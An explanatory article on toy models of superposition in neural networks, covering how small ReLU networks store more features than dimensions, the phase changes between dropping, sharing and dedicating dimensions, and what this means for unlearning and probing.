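# Toy models of superposition: how small networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, and whether one concept can be removed

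## What is a feature, and why would several share one neuron?

An artificial neural network uses superposition when one of its layers stores more features than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French" or "this picture contains a dog". Some of these features have to overlap, so one active feature looks a little like several others. Superposition is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal computations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

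The overlap also matters for removing something from a trained model, such as a dangerous skill or the text of a copyrighted book. If two concepts share space, an edit aimed at one may damage the other. The edit may also leave its target in the model and only stop it from appearing in the output.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A layer's activations are a list of m numbers, which can be treated as a vector h in m-dimensional space. A neuron is one coordinate of h. To compute a neuron's value, the network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant b (the bias), and in many layers applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

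The activations of a layer with two neurons can be plotted as points on a plane. Suppose that French text moves the point one unit to the right, and a mention of a dog moves it one unit up. French text without dogs lands at (1, 0), and French text about a dog lands at (1, 1), so each neuron tracks one feature. If both directions are rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise, French text without dogs lands at (0.71, 0.71), and English text about a dog lands at (-0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now change with both features, so studying them one at a time would not separate the features. But because the two directions are still at right angles, measuring the activations along each one recovers both original values exactly.

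*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of pictures to distinguish mixed neurons from overlapping features, which are easy to confuse. The next picture has five arrows in the same plane. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so some of the arrows must overlap. When the five are evenly spaced, a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31, called interference, along each neighbouring arrow, even though the neighbouring features are absent.

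The arrows are feature directions. Write W_i for the direction of feature i and x_i for its value on a given input. The activations are then a sum:

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + ... + x_n W_n

The claim that trained networks represent concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. A network may need complicated, nonlinear steps to work out from its letters whether a text is French, but the hypothesis says only that it represents the result as a direction. One argument for this is that each layer begins with a weighted sum, which can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. Older evidence comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the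 best description of every concept, from a weak one, in which this holds for some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

Turning the arrows did no harm above because nothing acted on the neurons separately, but ReLU does. It changes the dog text's values in the turned layer from (-0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), so the readings for "dog" and "French" are both 0.5. Researchers say that a layer with ReLU has a privileged basis, meaning that its neuron axes are special directions. This encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but often they don't.

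### What counts as a feature

Individual features, such as French text, are easy to name, but a general definition has proved hard to find. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, because it includes not only "cat" but also "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. The second counts only properties that a human can understand. But if AlphaFold, the model that predicts how proteins fold, relies on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, it would be odd to deny that the structure is a feature.

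Elhage and colleagues wrote with a different definition in mind, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify, for example, because curve detectors appear in one capable vision model after another. This definition avoids the trouble with the other two candidates, but they concede that it is slightly circular and decline to commit to it. It is also awkward to apply, since it may depend on a network that nobody has trained.

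Later work has not settled what "feature" means. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word both for a property of the input and for the part of the model that represents it. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle of a representation. The word can also refer to different kinds of vehicle, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among them. It is safest to use "feature" for the property and "feature direction" for the vector.

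Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true list of features. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a learned dictionary of directions, produce a coarser or finer list depending on the experimenter's settings, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the lists. This makes it less clear what removing a single concept would mean, since "chemistry" could be one feature on one list and four hundred on another.

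### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, and some do. But in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether some subtle property common to all three could explain this, they generated images that excited the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable. Neurons that respond to several different features like this are called polysemantic, and those that respond to a single feature are called monosemantic.

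*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces similar observations back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Geva and colleagues later counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

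A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons plausibly has one meaning, "cutlery", with several facets, but that is not plausible for a neuron that responds to dice and poetry. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) draws this distinction and acknowledges that it is subjective, because nobody has a formal account of shared meaning. Wherever the line is drawn, neurons with several meanings cause a practical problem. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

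### The superposition hypothesis

The proposed explanation is that networks represent more features (n) than they have dimensions (m), usually many more. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features.

Two mathematical facts help explain how several features can share one neuron. First, a space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Second, many features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active. Most positions in a photograph do not contain a dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. If S is the probability that a feature's value is zero, then p = 1 - S is the probability that it is active. When S is close to 1, two given features are seldom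 active together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and a function such as ReLU can remove small false readings. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models store information about people who presumably come up less than once in a million words. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time.

Olah and colleagues had already found something that looked like this in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that cleanly detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already isolated cars in one neuron, the mixing is unlikely to result from difficulty telling cars and dogs apart. As long as the two rarely appear together, later layers can still work out which is present, and the network needs fewer neurons. Olah and colleagues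 named this superposition.

Parts of this idea are older. Hinton and others described in 1986 how a concept can be distributed over many units, although such a code need not hold more features than dimensions, as the turned arrows show. Mathematicians in the field of compressed sensing had worked out when one can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements. The earliest reference to superposition in neural networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, by Arora, Li and colleagues (2016). A word such as "tie" has one vector but several senses, such as a piece of clothing, a drawn match and a physical act. Arora and colleagues argued that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have had as separate words. For two senses, they proved under a simple model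 of how text arises that each weight is the sense's share of the word's occurrences. They could then approximately recover the senses by sparse coding, which rewrites every word vector as a sum of a few directions from a shared set of about 2,000.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. If it is true, we would expect to see polysemantic neurons, but these alone are weak evidence for it. They also appear when feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons, even if those directions don't overlap. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

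### Unlearning and probes

Unlearning is the attempt to remove a piece of knowledge or an ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) names privacy and copyright among the motives. Another motive is safety. *ConceptGuard* (2026) explains that models tend to pick up hazardous knowledge from web-scale training text and that attackers can bypass a model's training to refuse, so there is a case for removing the ability itself.

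The usual formulation of unlearning, used in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), among others, has two datasets. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. An unlearning method takes the model's parameters and both sets and produces new parameters. The tester then checks that the model does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set, preferably with questions that the method did not train on.

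Both sets are only stand-ins, which causes problems. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to fail. In under-forgetting, the knowledge comes back when somebody rephrases the question. In over-forgetting, the method destroys unrelated knowledge, which is harder to test for because every fact outside the target should stay. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which training documents the model learned the lyrics from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of forget data affects both what a method can remove and what else it damages.

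A model can "forget" information to different degrees. Suppression stops the model from producing the answer but leaves the information inside it, while deletion removes the information. The strictest standard in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) requires the model to behave like one that never trained on the forget set, which the survey lists as an open challenge for large language models. The survey classifies most methods that adjust a model's weights through further training as suppression.

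Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone whether a network has deleted a concept or only suppressed it, so they also use probes. A probe is a separate predictor, often a very simple one, trained to guess a property from a network's activations. To test whether a layer still carries "this text is French", researchers collect its activations on French and other texts, train the probe on some of them and score it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, though the network may not use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because Shi and colleagues show that a probe limited to weighted sums can do badly on a feature that a nonlinear one reads almost perfectly. Superposition is the situation in which this happens.

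### Can one concept come out alone?

Suppose a layer stores features A and B in exactly opposite directions along one axis. Erasing that axis to remove B also erases A. Adjusting only the output for B can keep A intact, but the trace of B stays in the layer, where a small change might bring it back. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the problem this way. Research on superposition and unlearning has to establish whether both outcomes can be avoided, and whether this trade-off occurs in real models at all.

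Superposition is easier to study in a small network trained on synthetic data than in a language model, because the experimenter chooses the features. The input is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature by construction. After training, one can read each feature's direction W_i from the weights, measure how much any two directions overlap, and check how much of one feature remains after an edit aimed at another. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so when an edit aimed at one concept harms another, the cause is unclear. The two concepts may share a direction, the forget set may have been badly chosen, or the experimenter may have divided up the concepts in a way that does not match the network.

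The drawback of toy models is that they differ from the models people use. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of what they saw would generalise. They expected superposition itself to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns in which their small networks arranged the features.

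## How can a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition happens by training networks on a simple task. Each network compresses a list of n numbers into m numbers in its middle layer, where m is smaller than n, and then has to reproduce the original list. If more than m of the original numbers come back roughly right, the middle layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

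### The input, the network and the loss

Each feature, meaning one number in the input, is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent, and in most of the experiments they share the same S. Each feature also has an importance I_i, because some features are more useful than others. For a network much of whose task is telling dog breeds apart, a floppy-ear detector may be among the most useful features.

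The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

W is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction W_i. The first step therefore produces the sum of feature directions from the previous section. The second step, the readout, multiplies h by W^T, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. This measures h along each feature direction. The network then adds a bias b_i to each measurement and applies ReLU.

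*thoughts on toy models of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the model uses the same table, W, for both steps. If all the feature directions had length 1 and were at right angles, W^T would undo W exactly. They can't all be at right angles when n is larger than m, but if they nearly are, W^T is still close to the best choice. Reusing W also makes clear which direction belongs to each feature, whereas a separate readout table would supply a second candidate direction. The final ReLU stands in for the activation function that a real network would apply when it used the features in a computation.

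Putting the first step into the second gives the reading for feature i:

x'_i = ReLU( |W_i|² x_i + sum over j ≠ i of (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

Here |W_i| is the length of W_i. The dot product W_i · W_j measures how much two directions overlap. It is zero if they are at right angles, positive if they point partly the same way, and negative if they point partly opposite ways. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call the first term the signal and the second the interference. The network reconstructs a feature exactly if it has length 1, no overlaps and no bias.

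Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance:

L = sum over inputs and features of I_i (x_i - x'_i)²

### The same network without the ReLU

Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version, which is the same network without the final ReLU. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next, it stores the five most important features at right angles to one another and drops the other fifteen. For a dropped feature, W_i has length zero and the bias supplies the feature's average value, the best guess without any information. Making the features sparser doesn't change this solution. It resembles principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most.

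The linear network has nothing to gain from a sixth feature, and a formula that Elhage and colleagues adapted from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, shows why. For inputs that follow a bell curve, the loss of the linear network behaves like

sum over i of I_i (1 - |W_i|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of I_j (W_i · W_j)²

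Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit. It shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second sum is interference, which grows when stored features overlap.

With two equally important features and one dimension, each feature direction is a single number, w_1 or w_2. If u = w_1² and v = w_2², the formula becomes (1 - u)² + (1 - v)² + 2uv, which simplifies to 1 + (u + v - 1)². The minimum is 1, which the network can reach by storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other. Storing both at full length raises the value to 2, because the interference outweighs the benefit. If one feature is more important, the best solution keeps it and drops the other.

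Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved a general version for equally important features whose values are symmetric around zero. Compared with a network that always outputs zero, a linear network can reduce the error by at most m times the reduction from storing one feature perfectly, however its feature directions overlap. Training doesn't get stuck in a worse arrangement either, since Saxe and colleagues showed that the only stable end point keeps the m strongest patterns in the data.

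All this assumes that the features are independent. Suppose instead that two features always have the same value x, and that both directions are 0.71. Then h is 1.41x, and each reading is 0.71 times 1.41x, which is x. The linear network recovers both features from one dimension, and half of each reading comes from interference. Prieto and colleagues found this kind of helpful interference in networks trained to record which words occur in Wikipedia passages, where "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". They call it linear superposition, because a readout without a ReLU can recover the features. This doesn't work for independent features, so the rest of this section is about what the ReLU adds.

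### How the ReLU makes room

The errors of the ReLU network depend on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the loss by that number. With p = 1 - S as before, and L_k for the part of the loss that comes from inputs with k active features, they get

L = S^n L_0 + p S^(n-1) L_1 + ... + p^n L_n

When S is close to 1, nearly every input has one active feature or none, so the first two terms dominate. Because an empty input should produce an empty output, L_0 only penalizes positive biases, and L_1 is the more interesting term.

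Suppose that feature i is the only active one. The middle layer then holds h = x_i W_i. The reading for feature i is ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + b_i), and it should equal x_i. The reading for any other feature j is ReLU((W_i · W_j) x_i + b_j), and it should equal zero. Squaring the errors, weighting them by importance and averaging over the possible values of x_i gives

L_1 = sum over i of the average of I_i (x_i - ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + b_i))²

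  + sum over i ≠ j of the average of I_j ReLU((W_i · W_j) x_i + b_j)²

Feature benefit and interference both appear again, but the interference now passes through a ReLU. If W_i and W_j point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative. When only feature i is active and b_j isn't positive, the ReLU sets the output for feature j to zero, which is correct, so the negative interference adds nothing to the loss. In the linear network, negative interference adds as much to the loss as positive interference of the same size, because squaring removes the sign.

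Positive interference still causes errors, but a negative bias can reduce them. For the five evenly spaced arrows from the previous section, a bias of -0.31 would remove the false readings of 0.31, but would also subtract 0.31 from every correct reading. Longer feature directions can make up for part of that subtraction, although they also increase the interference.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out the best compromise for the limiting case in which exactly one feature is active. For the five directions, the best length is 1.17 and the best bias is -0.28. A fully active feature then reads as 1.09 instead of 1, and the false reading in each neighbour falls from 0.31 to 0.14. But a value of 0.5 reads as 0.40, and anything below about 0.21 reads as zero. For four directions arranged as a square, where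 no two overlap positively, the best length is 1 and the best bias is zero.

In this network, the bias is positive for a dropped feature, where it supplies the feature's average value, and negative for a stored feature with positive interference, where it removes noise.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through an example small enough to calculate by hand. There are two features, each either on (1) or off (0), and each is on with probability p, independently of the other. The middle layer has a single dimension. With W = [1, -1], the first feature pushes h up and the second pushes it down:

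h = x_1 - x_2

The readings are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(-h) for the second. Two features stored in exactly opposite directions like this are called an antipodal pair. The alternative is to store only the first feature and always read the second as zero. The table compares the two codes when p is 0.05.

| x_1, x_2 | Probability | h in the antipodal code | Antipodal readings | Squared error, antipodal | Squared error, one feature stored |
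|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | -1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

Storing only one feature causes an error of 1 whenever the other is on, so the average error is p. The antipodal code causes an error of 2, but only when both features are on, so its average error is 2p². At p = 0.05, these averages are 0.05 and 0.005. The antipodal code has the lower average error whenever p is below 1/2.

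This comparison is a little unfair to the code that drops a feature, because it guesses zero for the missing value. Guessing the average, p, lowers the error from p to p(1 - p), or from 0.05 to 0.0475 in the example. The antipodal code then has the lower error only when p is below 1/3. But its guess can also be improved, since h = 0 sometimes means that both features are on. If its readout could give any answer for each value of h, which isn't possible with a bias and a ReLU, the two codes would tie at p = 1/2 and the antipodal code would be better at every other p. These refinements hardly matter for rare features.

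### How well each feature comes back

The total error doesn't show how well the network recovers a particular feature. For that, Prieto and colleagues use a score called R²:

R² = 1 - (average squared error of the reading) / (variance of the feature)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the readings are no better than always guessing the feature's average. In the antipodal code, each feature has an average squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 - p). Its score is therefore

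R² = 1 - p/(1 - p)

At p = 0.05 this is 0.947, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

Without the ReLU, the score can't rise above 1/2. The best linear guess for the first feature is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, it gives 0.55 when only the first feature is on (the right answer is 1) and -0.45 when only the second is on (the right answer is 0). Both errors are about half. Making the features sparser makes these errors less common but reduces the variance in the same proportion, so the score stays at exactly 1/2. A linear probe would therefore make both features look half lost. Prieto and colleagues use the term non-linear superposition for cases where features can be recovered well, but not by a linear readout.

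A network can also have a high R² and still fail completely on some inputs. When both features are on, h is 0, just as it is when both are off. No readout, however complicated, can distinguish the two cases, because the middle layer has the same value in both. At p = 0.05, both features are on in only one input in 400, but that is one in twenty of the inputs where the first feature is on. With graded values, as in the original model, the loss is usually partial. If the features have the values 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, so the stronger feature is understated and the weaker one is lost.

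If the features are on together often enough, opposite directions stop being the best way for them to share a dimension. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher whose comment Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, calculated the loss exactly for two graded features in one dimension, leaving out the biases. When both features are important and frequently active, the best weights are close to 0.71 for both. Each reading is then the average of the two values, which is a poor record of either feature, but a better one than their difference.

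### The same saving in larger networks

*The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses the ReLU model at large scale and finds that the advantage of 2p² over p survives, even though a network with thousands of features can't keep every pair perfectly opposed. When the middle layer is very narrow compared with the number of features, the loss is proportional to p. As the layer gets wider, the loss soon drops to the order of p².

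In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found a similar pattern in trained networks with 10,000 equally important features and middle layers of many widths. In their main experiment, an average input had 50 active features, so each feature was active with probability p = 0.005. Dropping a feature adds about its variance to the loss, and that variance is nearly proportional to p. Once the layer is wide enough to store every feature, the total loss grows roughly as the square of the number of active features. Even the networks too narrow to store every feature stored more features than they had dimensions.

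The saving doesn't depend on using a ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced it with an odd power, such as cubing, and left out the bias. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks a false reading of 0.3 to 0.027, so it also suppresses small interference. They proved that if features are numerous and rare enough, a cubing network with overlapping directions can reduce the error by an amount of order pm³. Without overlaps, the reduction is only of order pm, the same as for a linear network. These results ignore constant factors, so they show how the advantage grows with width but not its exact size in a given network.

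### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition* is a network with five features of decreasing importance and a two-dimensional middle layer, which makes it possible to draw every feature direction as an arrow on a plane. Elhage and colleagues trained it at three levels of sparsity:

| Sparsity | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| None (every feature always active) | The two most important features, at right angles; the other three are missing |
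| 80% | The four most important features, as two antipodal pairs; the fifth is missing |
| 90% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

With no sparsity, the ReLU network does best by representing only the two most important features in its two dimensions, as the linear network does. Every feature is active on every input, so storing two features in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair, would constantly lose information about both.

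At 80% sparsity, each feature is active on one input in five. When two antipodal pairs are at right angles, features on different axes don't interfere, and features on the same axis interfere only negatively. The network therefore makes no errors on inputs with a single active feature, unless that feature is the fifth. Two or more features are active on 26% of inputs, but on some of these the active features lie on different axes, so the network can recover both.

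In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid overlapping positively with one another, so a plane can hold only four. Adding a fifth feature would create positive interference, some of which would affect the more important features. At 80% sparsity, that interference would add more error than representing the least important feature would remove.

At 90% sparsity, only 8% of inputs have two or more active features, so most of the remaining error comes from features that are active alone. The pentagon has a clear advantage on these inputs, because it recovers all five features approximately, while the two pairs recover four perfectly and miss the fifth altogether. If the five features are equally important and exactly one is active at a time, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 0.016 for the pentagon and 0.057 for the two pairs, even when the bias supplies the best constant guess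 for the missing feature.

Elhage and colleagues found much the same behavior in larger ReLU networks, which they trained with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions. The second set of results looked like a scaled-up version of the first. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions first, usually in antipodal pairs, and at the highest sparsity levels all the features shared dimensions. Several other researchers, including McGrath at DeepMind and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI, reproduced the basic results with their own code.

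The neat pictures depend on some selection. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions surprisingly hard to train, harder than networks with three, so they trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. A single run can easily end in a worse arrangement. In a typical run with six equally important features and two dimensions, Chen and colleagues saw the network store four features for a while and then jump to five. It stayed there with a loss of about 0.069 or a little less, although storing all six as a hexagon would have lowered the loss to 0.048.

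## What decides whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped?

A trained network can drop a feature, store it along a direction that overlaps with others, or give it its own dimension. All three outcomes appeared in the five-feature network as the features became rarer. But many things changed at once in that experiment, so Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest possible case to find out what changes a feature's outcome.

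### Two features competing for one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues fixed the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability p that each feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, named after the charts that show whether water is ice, liquid or steam at a given temperature and pressure.

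They also compared three solutions on paper. W = [1, 0] drops the second feature, W = [0, 1] drops the first, and W = [1, -1] stores both as an antipodal pair. If active features take values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bias supplies the average of any dropped feature, the losses are:

- second feature dropped: I (p/3 - p²/4)
- first feature dropped: p/3 - p²/4
- both stored as a pair: (1 + I) p²/6

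The first two are the variance of the missing feature times its importance. The pair makes errors only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that smaller value averages 1/6. Comparing the three formulas shows which solution is best:

| p | Second feature dropped | Both features share | First feature dropped |
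|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | I below 1 | never | I above 1 |
| 0.5 | I below 0.67 | I from 0.67 to 1.5 | I above 1.5 |
| 0.3 | I below 0.24 | I from 0.24 to 4.2 | I above 4.2 |
| 0.1 | I below 0.06 | I from 0.06 to 17.5 | I above 17.5 |

Rarer features can therefore share a dimension even if their importances differ greatly. At p = 0.1, sharing is best over the whole range of importances that Elhage and colleagues tested. Two equally important features should share a dimension whenever p is below 4/7. The limit was 1/3 for the on/off features in the previous section, because a collision erased both values completely.

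The table also shows why the change is abrupt. At p = 0.3, raising I from 0.23 to 0.25 switches the second feature's weight from 0 to -1, without intermediate values. The lowest achievable loss is continuous, because both solutions have a loss of about 0.019 where they cross, but its slope drops there from 0.078 per unit of importance to 0.015. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The trained networks showed the same three regions. Elhage and colleagues found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions, where the extra feature can also share a dimension with one of the others, or take its own dimension while the other two share one.

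Some of this sharpness comes from comparing only three solutions. McGrath's exact calculation covers every pair of weights, though without biases. In part of the diagram, the best weights change gradually with sparsity, which explains why the trained diagram is blurred around the point where the three regions meet. In other parts, the loss has two minima, and the best solution still jumps from one to the other.

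One such jump leads to a fourth regime, which McGrath called "confused feature". This is the case from the previous section where both weights are close to 0.71. When the features are equally important, it replaces the antipodal pair once p rises above about 0.58. Its loss is then p/3 - p²/4, which equals the loss of a network with biases that drops one feature, so the regime matters mainly for networks without biases.

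### How much of a dimension does a feature have?

Features can share a dimension in different proportions. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |W_i|² / sum over j of (unit W_i · W_j)²

where "unit W_i" is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features together lie along its direction.

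For a feature of length 1 at right angles to all others, D_i is 1/1 = 1. In the antipodal pair W = [1, -1], the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (-1)² = 2, so each feature has half a dimension. For a dropped feature, the formula gives 0/0, and D_i is 0 by convention.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work with a quantity they call capacity:

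C_i = |W_i|⁴ / sum over j of (W_i · W_j)²

This is the same number. Multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by |W_i|² gives C_i, as Shi and colleagues point out.

Scherlis and colleagues also interpret C_i as the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading, before any ReLU, when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is why the antipodal pair's dimensionality and best linear R² are both 1/2. A ReLU can recover much more from the same directions, so a dimensionality of 1/2 doesn't mean that half of the feature is lost.

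### A fixed budget

The features' capacities can't add up to more than m, the number of dimensions. Feature i's capacity, C_i, is calculated from its dot products with all n features, including itself. If this row of n numbers is rescaled to length 1, C_i is the square of its i-th entry.

The rows for all the features lie in the same subspace of n-dimensional space. This subspace has at most m dimensions, because the layer has only m. The i-th entry of a length-1 vector in the subspace can't be larger than the length of the projection of the i-th axis's unit vector onto the subspace. The squares of these n lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most m.

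With 20 features in 5 dimensions, for example, the average feature can have at most a quarter of a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues also proved that the dimensions can be divided among the features in any way, as long as each feature gets between 0 and 1 and the total is m, the number of dimensions. Trained toy models seem to use nearly all of the available dimensions, according to *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026).

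Training then amounts to dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. Assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. At the best solution, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions with others, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first increment would reduce the loss by less than this shared amount, and a full dimension if the last increment still reduces it by more.

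Whether features share dimensions depends on how the benefit of extra capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If each increase helps less than the one before, splitting a dimension between features can be worthwhile. If each increase helps more, it is better to give one feature a full dimension before giving any capacity to another, so no features share.

### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a model that computes something instead of reconstructing its input. The target is a single number, y = v_1 x_1² + ... + v_n x_n², where the coefficient v_i plays the role of importance. The network has m neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the network adds up the results and a bias. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss with the best bias is

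L = (k - 1) × sum over i of (|W_i|² - v_i)² + 2 × sum over i ≠ j of (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum is the benefit of storing features correctly, and the second is interference, much as in the linear network of the previous section. The new quantity is k, the kurtosis of the features. For a feature with mean 0, kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is 3 for a normal distribution and much larger for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

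When k is 3, both sums have weight 2. This is the balance of the linear network, which never gained anything from sharing. Above 3, errors in the stored features cost more relative to interference, and sharing pays for features of intermediate importance. At 3 or below, the best solution gives whole dimensions to the m features with the largest coefficients and drops the rest. (If coefficients are equal and k is exactly 3, sharing is just as good, but no better.)

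Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is zero with probability 1 - p and otherwise uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6 and equals 18 at p = 0.1. Suppose one neuron is available for two such features, both with p = 0.1. If one feature's coefficient is twice the other's, the best split gives that feature 0.71 of the dimension and the other 0.29. It gets the whole dimension only when its coefficient is at least 8.5 times the other's.

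Sparsity often leads to sharing because it usually raises a feature's kurtosis above 3, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a kurtosis that high. Values drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, are almost never exactly zero, yet their kurtosis is 6. A feature that is zero 60% of the time and otherwise either +1 or -1 has a kurtosis of only 2.5, so in this model it would never share.

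The number 3 is also specific to this model. Shi and colleagues stress that the result depends on the quadratic loss and on features being centred on zero. In the original ReLU model, features are never negative, and the threshold for two equally important features is 4/7 or 1/3, depending on whether their values are graded.

Scherlis and colleagues compared the two models with six features in three or five dimensions and several activation functions. In their quadratic model, a feature's capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1 with its importance when the features were sparse, and jumped when they weren't. The reconstruction model had a large region where capacity stayed near 1/2, presumably because the features were in antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in that model shared a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which never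 happened in the quadratic model.

The network's architecture also affects how features are stored. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied toy networks that send each input to some of several smaller networks, called experts. The phase diagrams of individual experts differed from those of ordinary networks, and in some set-ups one expert specialised in the most important feature instead of storing it in a shared dimension.

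### Partial and full representation in large networks

With thousands of features, there are too many possible arrangements to compare one by one, so Guo and colleagues looked at the lengths of all the feature directions in their networks with 10,000 features. In narrow networks the lengths fell into two clear groups, one near zero (the dropped features) and one of ordinary size. All the features were equally important and equally frequent, so which ones a network drops must depend on randomness in training, such as the starting weights.

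As Guo and colleagues widened the middle layer, the network stored more features, until none were left near zero. They call the stage before that point partial representation and the stage after it full representation. The fraction of stored features rises steadily to 1, whereas the two-feature network changes abruptly. The two results are compatible because each feature is still either clearly stored or nearly absent.

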